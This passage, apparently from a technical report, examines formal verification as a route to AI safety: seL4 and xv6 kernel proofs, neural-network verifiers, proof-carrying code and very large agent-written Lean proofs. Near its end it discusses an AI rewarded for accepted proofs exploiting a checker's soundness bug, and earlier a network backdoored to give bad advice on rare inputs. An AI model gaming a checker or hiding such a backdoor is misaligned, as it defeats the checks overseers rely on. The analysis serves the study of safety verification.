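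He calls this argument vastly over-simplified. Real modules differ in size, their specifications add up to more than the original one, and somebody must prove that the modules together do what the whole system should. Dividing the system can still save much of the effort. If describing the interfaces makes each of ten specifications 50 percent longer, the total cost is only 22.5 percent of the undivided cost, excluding the proof that the modules work together. The saving disappears when each specification becomes about 3.2 times as long (the square root of ten).

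If modules stay the same size while the system grows, the exponent a also falls from 2 to 1. At seL4's rate, a 500-line module would take about two person-weeks to verify, so 20,000 such modules (10 million lines) would take around 760 person-years instead of 15 million. This estimate excludes the work of joining the modules, which could be large.

Heiser doubts that any of this would reduce the effort of verifying seL4 itself. He jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". Almost everything in it depends on everything else, and much of the proof concerns invariants of the whole kernel. Work on invariants took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years, going by the figures from Klein and colleagues. Every supposedly similar but more modular kernel that Heiser has seen gave up generality or speed.

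In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) describes LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4 and is built from separate programs, most of them under 500 lines. Because the kernel prevents these programs from interfering with one another except through fixed channels, engineers can verify each one alone, and early attempts suggest that automatic tools can do it. The kernel proof took a lot of effort, but it makes these easier, separate proofs possible.

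### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser objects that this ratio depends on how much the researchers chose to prove. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this out, but a function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each extra requirement lengthens the proof and so raises the ratio, while the code stays the same.

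Heiser gives figures for six verified systems, two of them anonymous because he did not want to single out their authors. People wrote the proofs of seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM using interactive provers. The other three systems used automatic provers, which try to prove each goal with a solver similar to a SAT solver but able to handle arithmetic and other theories. Sizes are in thousands of lines. The last column, calculated from his figures, is the proof size divided by the square of the specification size.

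| System | Proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof / code | Proof / specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| XXX | automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| YYY | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

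seL4 has the least efficient proof of the six by the usual ratio, but the most efficient of the three interactive proofs after adjusting for quadratic growth. The proofs of the two larger systems that used automatic provers are still more efficient. XXX's proof is less efficient, perhaps because effort that doesn't depend on size makes up a larger share of a very small project.

Six systems that differ in language, tools and aims can't establish a law, and Heiser warns against reading too much into so few cases. Klein and colleagues also note that no formula can work for every statement, since Fermat's Last Theorem is short but took centuries to prove. They hope only for estimates within a class of similar programs whose specifications involve no deep mathematics.

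### Keeping the proof current

The seL4 team reruns every proof automatically after each change, which identifies the parts that no longer hold, and people then repair them. Klein and colleagues could not give a general formula for the cost, but they recorded several cases:

| Change to the kernel | Code affected | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | a day's programming | 2–3 days |
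| New call that runs a short series of existing calls | a day's programming | about a week at most |
| Reply capabilities | under 5 percent | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12 percent changed, 37 percent added | 1.5–2 person-years |

A small code change can require a lot of proof work, as happened when seL4's designers added reply capabilities to speed up messages. A capability is a token that lets a program use a particular object in the kernel. Creating or deleting one safely depends on many conditions, so the kernel had tightly restricted when either could happen. Reply capabilities, however, are created when a message arrives and deleted after a single use. This broke several invariants, and the team had to prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel. The repair took 17 percent of the original proof effort, although the change involved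 less than 5 percent of the code.

The effort of proof affects what goes into the kernel. Developers test changes on a separate copy and discuss them with the proof team before adding them to the main version. In 2014 the fastest unverified version sent a message in 188 processor cycles, against 227 for the verified one. The team could have verified the faster version, but each further gain in speed was small and required another round of proof. On the other hand, engineers no longer had to fix implementation bugs, one of the most common reasons for changing code.

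Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million lines by 2026, about five times the 2009 figure, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Much of the growth comes from proving more properties on more types of processor. In June 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) finished the main correctness proof on RISC-V processors for a version of seL4 that limits each task's processor time. The feature's designers had published it in 2018. In August Proofcraft completed the proof that seL4 prevents information leaks on 64-bit Arm processors, with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. As of March 2026, the proofs still covered only one processor core.

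### Heiser's forecast and the xv6 proof

In April 2025 Heiser gave automatic provers "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. He also didn't expect anyone to verify a kernel truly like seL4 at much lower cost in the near future.

The best test so far is xv6, a small Unix-style teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Its developers did not design it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify it in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. Even if both researchers worked full-time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4, or 20 including its tools. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

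In some respects they proved more than the seL4 team had. Their theorem covers the boot code, the assembly code, eight processor cores running at once and a file system that must survive power cuts. It does not rely on the compiler being correct, and neither do the seL4 proofs since the team extended them to the compiled kernel. Unlike the seL4 proofs, however, it does not establish that the system ever responds or that one program's private data cannot leak to another. xv6 also lacks seL4's intricate system of capabilities.

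Heiser's first forecast still stands as he worded it, because the agents wrote proofs in Rocq, an interactive prover, and did not rely on an automatic solver. His broader expectation about cost has held up poorly. Within eighteen months, agents had taken over most of the labour that made interactive proof expensive for xv6, a kernel only slightly smaller than seL4. People still had to design the structure of the xv6 proof, and agents got stuck on several parts until the researchers supplied suitable abstractions. Agents have also written proofs for ordinary software, including the 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

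Proof length is a poor measure of effort when agents write the proofs. The agent-written xv6 development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which about 725,000 concern the kernel itself. That is 109 lines of proof per line of code, nearly six times seL4's ratio, for far less human labour. When an agent later translated everything into Lean, the result was about half as long. Effort was proportional to proof length when people wrote every line, but agents can write long proofs with little human labour. It isn't clear whether agents' work also grows with the square of the specification's size, and one kernel is not enough evidence to tell.

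Maintenance also takes less effort with an agent. Any edit to xv6 can shift instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs everywhere. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would be willing to repair the proofs each time, but an agent repaired them within several hours. The slowest work was changing existing specifications and invariants, since one change could require edits to many other files. The seL4 team had much the same trouble with reply capabilities.

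## Neural networks as aircraft controllers

The people who verified seL4 and xv6 could write an invariant for each data structure because a programmer had designed it for a purpose. Neural networks lack this starting point because training adjusts their numerical weights until their answers are good enough, and nobody decides what any one weight is for. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case for verifying neural networks.

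*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small neural networks trained to imitate the lookup table of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried about the memory this would need on certified aircraft hardware. The networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system picks the lowest score. Earlier certification work relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between the simulated points.

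### Two units by hand

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total; otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. If it is known which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Verification is difficult because units switch on and off as the input changes.

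Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network adds them. To prove that the result never exceeds 1.5, a verifier can go through all four combinations:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs that cause this | Result | Largest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x above 0 | x | 1 |
| off | on | x below 0 | −x | 1 |
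| off | off | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

The property holds. But each undecided unit has two possible states, so n of them can give up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network.

The table also suggests why real cases can be easier. If the verifier assumes that unit 1 is on, unit 2 must be off, so one guess settles both. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' method, used this. It extended the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear constraints, by temporarily letting units hold inconsistent values and repairing them one at a time. It split a unit into an on case and an off case only after five repairs had failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

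### Ten days of computing

Tools before Reluplex could handle networks of at most 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on a single network and others on as many as 45. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total, including 50 hours for one property on one network. Five more checks ran out of time.

Reluplex found counterexamples to two of the properties. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for. The eighth property failed because a network's output differed from the table it was supposed to approximate, an error the engineers planned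 to fix by retraining the network. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly sound, although safeguards kept the errors small.

### Bounds in place of cases

Most leading tools now work with bounds. In the two-unit example, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is too weak to prove the limit of 1.5 because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, although the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

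Linear bounds express each unit's output in terms of x. Over the whole range, the first unit's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives a sum of at most 1, which proves the property without checking separate cases. A tool can carry such bounds through a network layer by layer. This takes little more work than running the network a few times, and it runs well on graphics processors.

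In deeper networks, the bounds loosen with each layer. If they are too loose to prove the property, the tool picks an undecided unit or a range of inputs and splits the problem in two. Each half has tighter bounds. The tool drops a half once its bounds prove the property, and keeps splitting the rest. This method, called branch and bound, still has to check an exponential number of cases in the worst case.

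The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for the ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of about two minutes each. Three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property. The table gives times for one of them, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. The competition numbers its problems but doesn't name them, so the table matches them to the 2017 properties by order.

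| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | proved for 41 networks in 110 hours, timed out on 4 | proved for all 45, under 3 seconds each |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
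| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | timed out | false, 1.8 seconds |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | false, 11 hours | false, 1.4 seconds |

Better hardware explains part of this, since the 2026 machine had 32 virtual processors and a graphics card. But the improvement is a factor of thousands on the same networks. In the cost model with size to the power a, this is a very large fall in d, and it gives little evidence about a.

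### How much the tools can solve

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting produced 544 proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 2,575 solved problems for the same winner, but on 16 benchmarks instead of 24, so the totals aren't comparable.

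A tool called vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude, which suggests that AI is making verifiers easier to build as well as proofs easier to find.

Most of the problems on image networks concern local robustness. A typical one asks whether a network keeps the same label for an image when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. The other properties vary widely:

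| Networks | Parameters | Property | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | stability of flight | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advice | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | robustness | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | robustness | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | robustness | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
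| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | robustness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

A success rate of 94 percent doesn't carry over to networks in everyday use. People often shrink or simplify a network before entering it as a benchmark. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the designers of an object-detection benchmark replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

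The verifiers also make mistakes. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, far more than any other entry. The proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but accepting a proof requires trusting the verifier that produced it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

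### The network in flight

A proof that the network advises a right turn when an intruder comes from the left does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. That depends on how both aircraft move and what the network advises for the rest of the encounter. Katz and colleagues left verifying the whole encounter to future work. Researchers call a check of the network alone open-loop, and a check of the network steering a model of the aircraft closed-loop.

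A closed-loop check starts from a set of possible positions and speeds. It computes all the advice the network could give for them, moves the aircraft model one step forward under each advisory, and repeats. In ACAS Xu, the advice also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. Each computed set is an overapproximation, and its error carries over into the next step. If each step widened the set by an unnecessary 5 percent, after 60 steps it would be almost 19 times as wide as necessary, and false alarms would be likely.

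Verifiers can avoid checking a long chain of steps by using an invariant, here a set of collision-free states that the system cannot leave in a single step. One of the 2026 benchmarks, cersyve, takes this approach for control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the controller, the model of motion and the proposed invariant into one network, so that ordinary open-loop tools can check it. Three tools solved all 12 problems, half of which had counterexamples.

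Someone still has to supply the invariant and the model of motion. In the quadrotor benchmark, the model is itself a small network that researchers trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that approximation is accurate.

### Why size is a poor guide

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. No verifier in the competition handles networks close to that size.

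Yet even among small networks, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The verifier PyRAT solved five sixths of the problems on VGG-16 but only a tenth of those on the quadrotor controller, which is half a million times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, so most units stay on or stay off. The quadrotor problems cover regions of possible flight states.

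Katz and colleagues had already measured how the size of the input region affects verification time for one ACAS Xu network. They took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice at one test point stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01. Proving this for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours, some 2,400 times as long.

Other evidence from the competition supports this. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the network computes the same function. When Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University widened a network trained to recognise small images, the share of checks that took more than 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent for small pixel changes, but stayed at 1.3 percent for larger ones.

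Kaulen had trained these networks to be easy to verify, which made them less accurate. At the larger pixel changes, they classified at most 58 percent of ordinary test images correctly, on a dataset where networks without this training exceed 95 percent. An AI developer who wanted a verifiable proposer might have to accept a less capable one.

Another problem with verifying language models is deciding what to prove. The safeNLP benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, after someone rephrases it. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and takes those numbers as input. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to 662, but none of its proofs covers the language model.

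### Shorter proofs from understanding

A verifier that knows how a network works can avoid checking many cases. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's weights, the algorithm it learned in training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average they were right for 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

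These networks turned out to work in a simple way. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy what they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this to construct 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, three of which show the pattern:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9 percent |
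| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Also assume the worst about all clearly smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2 percent |

The second proof works because the network takes a weighted average over the numbers it reads. An input that mixes several smaller numbers can't do worse than the worst input that repeats one of them, so the proof can leave the mixtures out. The saving grows as the network reads more numbers. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs to run, while the second proof would need only about six times as many operations as it does for four. Here, understanding the network reduces how fast the required computation grows, whereas the faster tools for ACAS Xu mainly reduced the amount required.

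But the shorter proofs also guarantee less, because they replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for every leftover error. The actual errors are small and largely harmless, but nobody can show this without doing the full calculation. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true one, which made the guarantee worthless. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the simple explanation more closely had stronger guarantees.

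Errors of this kind would probably build up over the many layers of a large model, and Gross and colleagues regard them as the main obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a later paper, treats the method more modestly, as a way to grade explanations of a network. It counts an explanation as better if it gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof.

### Checking the advice instead

The designs that Dalrymple and colleagues favour can avoid most of this by checking the network's output instead of verifying the network itself. In an aircraft, a separate program would take the current positions and the network's chosen turn, then use a model of flight to confirm that the turn keeps the aircraft apart, whatever the intruder does within stated limits. The program considers one situation and one turn, so its work is the same whether the network has 13,000 parameters or a trillion. Engineers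 could also retrain the network as often as they liked without verifying it.

The drawback of checking advice in flight is that nobody knows before take-off how often the network will give bad advice. When the program rejects a turn, the aircraft needs another immediately, perhaps from a simple backup controller, and a network whose advice keeps failing the check is of little use. Each check also has to finish before the next piece of advice is due. A proof about the network can take all night, because it covers every input in its region and engineers need it only once per version.

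Some properties also can't be checked from a single output. Local robustness means that similar situations get the same advice, and the eighth ACAS Xu property concerned consistency with earlier advice. A network could violate either one even if each turn it advised was safe individually. It could also give good advice on all ordinary inputs and bad advice on a rare one that somebody planted during training. A proof about the network could rule this out in advance, but a program that checks outputs could catch it only in flight, and only if the bad advice broke a rule in the specification.

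## Outputs that come with their own proofs

A program that checks an aircraft's turns in flight has to determine whether each turn is safe. The proposer could do that work instead and attach a proof to each output, leaving the checker only the mechanical task of confirming the proof's steps. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University built such a system for software, which they called proof-carrying code.

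### Policy, proof and checker

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating-system kernel can safely run code from an untrusted source. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the code may assume when it starts, which operations are safe and which rules of logic a proof may use. The producer writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy and sends the code and proof to the kernel. The kernel checks the proof once, then runs the code at full speed without further checks.

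In one example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user, and a user's code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program reads both words and adds one to the data if the tag allows it. The kernel works backwards through the instructions to compute the condition that makes them all safe, so it does not rely on the producer to state what needs proving. Here, both words must be readable, and the data word must be writable whenever the tag is not zero. The policy guarantees this, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

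If someone removes the test of the tag, the computed condition now requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag, and the old proof no longer proves it. An attacker could replace both the code and the proof, but any pair that passes the check is safe under the policy.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that a kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether an application wants it. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. They wrote four filters in assembly language for a 175-megahertz processor:

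| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |
| IP and ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |

Finding a proof took five to ten seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those written in the usual interpreted language, whose interpreter checks every memory access at run time. After 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the university's network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

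The largest filter had almost six times as many instructions as the smallest but took only three times as long to check. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program. This can happen when a program has a long run of conditionals, because each one splits the rest of the program into two cases, and 30 in a row create about a billion. A producer can avoid this by stating an invariant after each conditional, which divides the proof into 30 pieces with two cases each. Necula and Lee suspected they had not met the problem because they wrote their programs by hand, and people find programs with so many conditionals hard to understand. An AI proposer might not find them hard, and might write them freely.

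### The proposal for AI

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proof-carrying code to powerful AI systems and the machines they use. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only code that came with a valid proof. People would need to understand only the specification and a checker of a few hundred lines, but they would also have to trust the hardware that enforces the rule. Companies that sell AI would pay for the proofs, much as drug companies pay for clinical trials.

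Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a safe system can always meet this demand. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. One valid proof that the ten warehouse robots never collide would go through all 10^20 of their joint states, and a checker would need thousands of years to read it. Checking a proof takes little computation relative to its length, so the computation needed depends on whether a short proof exists.

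### Short and long certificates

Some claims always have short certificates. To show that a design has a bug within 50 steps, someone can list the steps, and a program can replay them. Such problems belong to the complexity class NP, the set of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time.

A safety claim is the opposite claim, that no run of 50 steps reaches a bad state. Such claims belong to the class coNP, where "no" answers have short certificates. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with short proofs for all true claims of this kind exists only if NP equals coNP. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Short proofs for all true claims about runs of any length would require NP to equal PSPACE, which is even less likely.

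The boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large the gap between the two kinds of certificate can be. It asks whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, a set of three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A split of the first 7,824 numbers fits in less than a kilobyte, and a program can check it in a second. The proof that 7,825 is impossible fills almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much.

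Finding this proof took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took another 16,000. Dividing the problem into cases took up most of the 35,000 hours. The solver then took an average of 48 seconds to prove each of a million cases, and the checker took 61 seconds to confirm it. The full proof was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild it. Rebuilding takes about 13,000 hours, so checking the proof from this file takes nearly twice as much processor time.

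Using a checker that had itself been proved correct took even more computation. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker, verified in Rocq, that confirmed a regenerated version of the same proof. Regenerating it took 508 days of processor time, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The detailed format kept the checker simple but increased the size of the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

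These figures don't show that the theorem needs a long proof, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether mathematicians could find a short, readable one. The pigeonhole principle does have a proven lower limit on proof length, but the limit applies only to proofs by resolution, the rule on which most SAT solvers are based. Resolution takes "x or A" and "not x or B" and derives "A or B". Under the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The corresponding SAT formula has a variable for every pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and its clauses require every pigeon to have a hole and no two pigeons to share one. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that any resolution proof that this formula has no solution needs a number of steps exponential in n.

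The proof becomes short if it can introduce definitions. Suppose n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the removed pigeon left empty. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons into one hole, which is impossible. Cook showed in 1976 that resolution with definitions can express this argument in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^4. Lean and the format of the 200-terabyte proof both allow definitions, so Haken's limit doesn't apply to either.

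A more capable proposer may therefore produce proofs that are easier to check, because it finds better definitions. But if NP and coNP differ, every proof system leaves some true safety claims without short proofs. The checker can limit its work by rejecting any proof above a fixed length, but then some safe outputs can't be used. Often the proposer can submit a different output that is easier to prove safe. In Necula and Lee's system, for example, a producer who could not prove that a memory access was safe could add a test to the program, which would make the program slightly slower but simplify the proof.

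### Questioning the prover

A checker can also confirm some claims without reading a whole proof, by asking the prover random questions. Around 1990 Lance Fortnow and three colleagues found the main technique for such interactive proofs, and Adi Shamir extended it to every claim in PSPACE. One such claim is that a system described by a short program never reaches a bad state, however many states it has.

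The technique turns a claim about all assignments to a formula into a claim about a polynomial. Three of the four assignments to x and y satisfy the formula "x or y". The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 for those three and 0 for the fourth, so its values over all four add up to 3. A prover can convince a checker of this total in three steps:

1. The prover sends x + 1, which is the polynomial's sum over y = 0 and y = 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and confirms that 1 + 2 = 3.
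2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, so the remaining sum should be 5 + 1 = 6. The prover sends the polynomial for x = 5, which is 5 − 4y, and the checker confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6.
3. The checker picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23. It then calculates the original polynomial at x = 5 and y = 7 and also gets −23.

If the prover falsely claims a total of 4, it has to send a wrong polynomial in the first step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and 2x + 1 meets x + 1 only at x = 0. If the random value is anything else, the prover must defend another false total in the second step. At x = 5, that total is 11 instead of 6. The checker will almost certainly find the error in the third step.

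For a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, the checker needs about 100 such rounds instead of 2^100 evaluations. If it works modulo a 128-bit prime, the probability that it accepts a false claim is below one in 10^33. A confirmed total of zero shows that no assignment satisfies the formula, and a safety claim also has this form.

The prover's workload has kept this method out of everyday verification. In the standard protocol, an honest prover adds up values over all 2^100 assignments and can't use the shortcuts that make SAT solvers practical. Couillard, Czerner, Esparza and Majumdar addressed this in *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) by building a prover on binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions with duplicate parts merged, used in model checking. Their prover took a constant factor longer than the same calculation without a proof, and the checker's time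 was negligible. But the diagrams can grow exponentially.

A related method produces a short cryptographic proof that a given program ran correctly. In principle, a company could run Lean on an enormous proof and send a buyer a few kilobytes showing that Lean had accepted it. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built such a system for Lean in 2024, but with a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, it could handle only about 14 percent of the theorems in the Mathlib library.

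### Checking proofs of millions of lines

The largest Lean proofs show how much work ordinary checking takes. Dozens of Claude agents worked on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens. The final version relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, agents in the first attempts lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and stores each statement separately from its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one remaining on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem.

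To compile such a proof, Lean expands the agents' short commands into complete proofs, which its kernel then checks. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried this, as he recounts in another post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his finding that the proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

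A user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, built Mathlib in 20 to 25 minutes on two Linux computers. Twenty times that is seven or eight hours, and the 96-core machine probably needs less. The estimate is rough because Mathlib has grown since then, but checking takes hours, while writing took dozens of agents 11 days. Human review was far slower. Reviewers took two months to find a serious gap in the original proof that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993, and he needed about another year to fix it.

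The Fermat proof has more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, and each line takes three or four times as long to compile. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof, with a median of 63 lines, compared with 8,312 files and a median of 186 lines in Mathlib. The small files may explain part of the difference in compile time per line, because Lean has to load whatever each file depends on.

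In October the company Axiom Math released a still larger proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube onto itself, and the classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The new proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every step. If each line takes as long to compile as in the Fermat proof, checking the whole proof would take about three times as long as checking Fermat's, or roughly a day by the same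 estimate.

The classification has about 2,900 lines of Lean per printed page. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page. The classification is twice as long as the Stacks Project on paper and 2.7 times as long in Lean. Formal length may grow somewhat faster than written length, but two projects on different subjects are too few to establish a trend. The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages, because the agents also had to formalise much of the earlier mathematics he relied on.

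Anthropic and Axiom paid to produce these proofs, and anyone with a large enough machine can check them. But Buzzard had to borrow a machine from the company whose work he was checking, and a regulator would presumably want its own.

### Errors in the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published an account of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, an error that could make it accept a proof of a false statement and, in principle, of any statement. People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to come across such an error, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted has more incentive to exploit one. For this reason, Buzzard looked for signs of cheating in the Fermat proof. According to The Next Web, he asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it flagged about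 100 of the 13.4 million lines.

Lean's kernel is also much larger than the 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite. It runs to thousands of lines because it works out steps that a simpler checker would require the proof to spell out.

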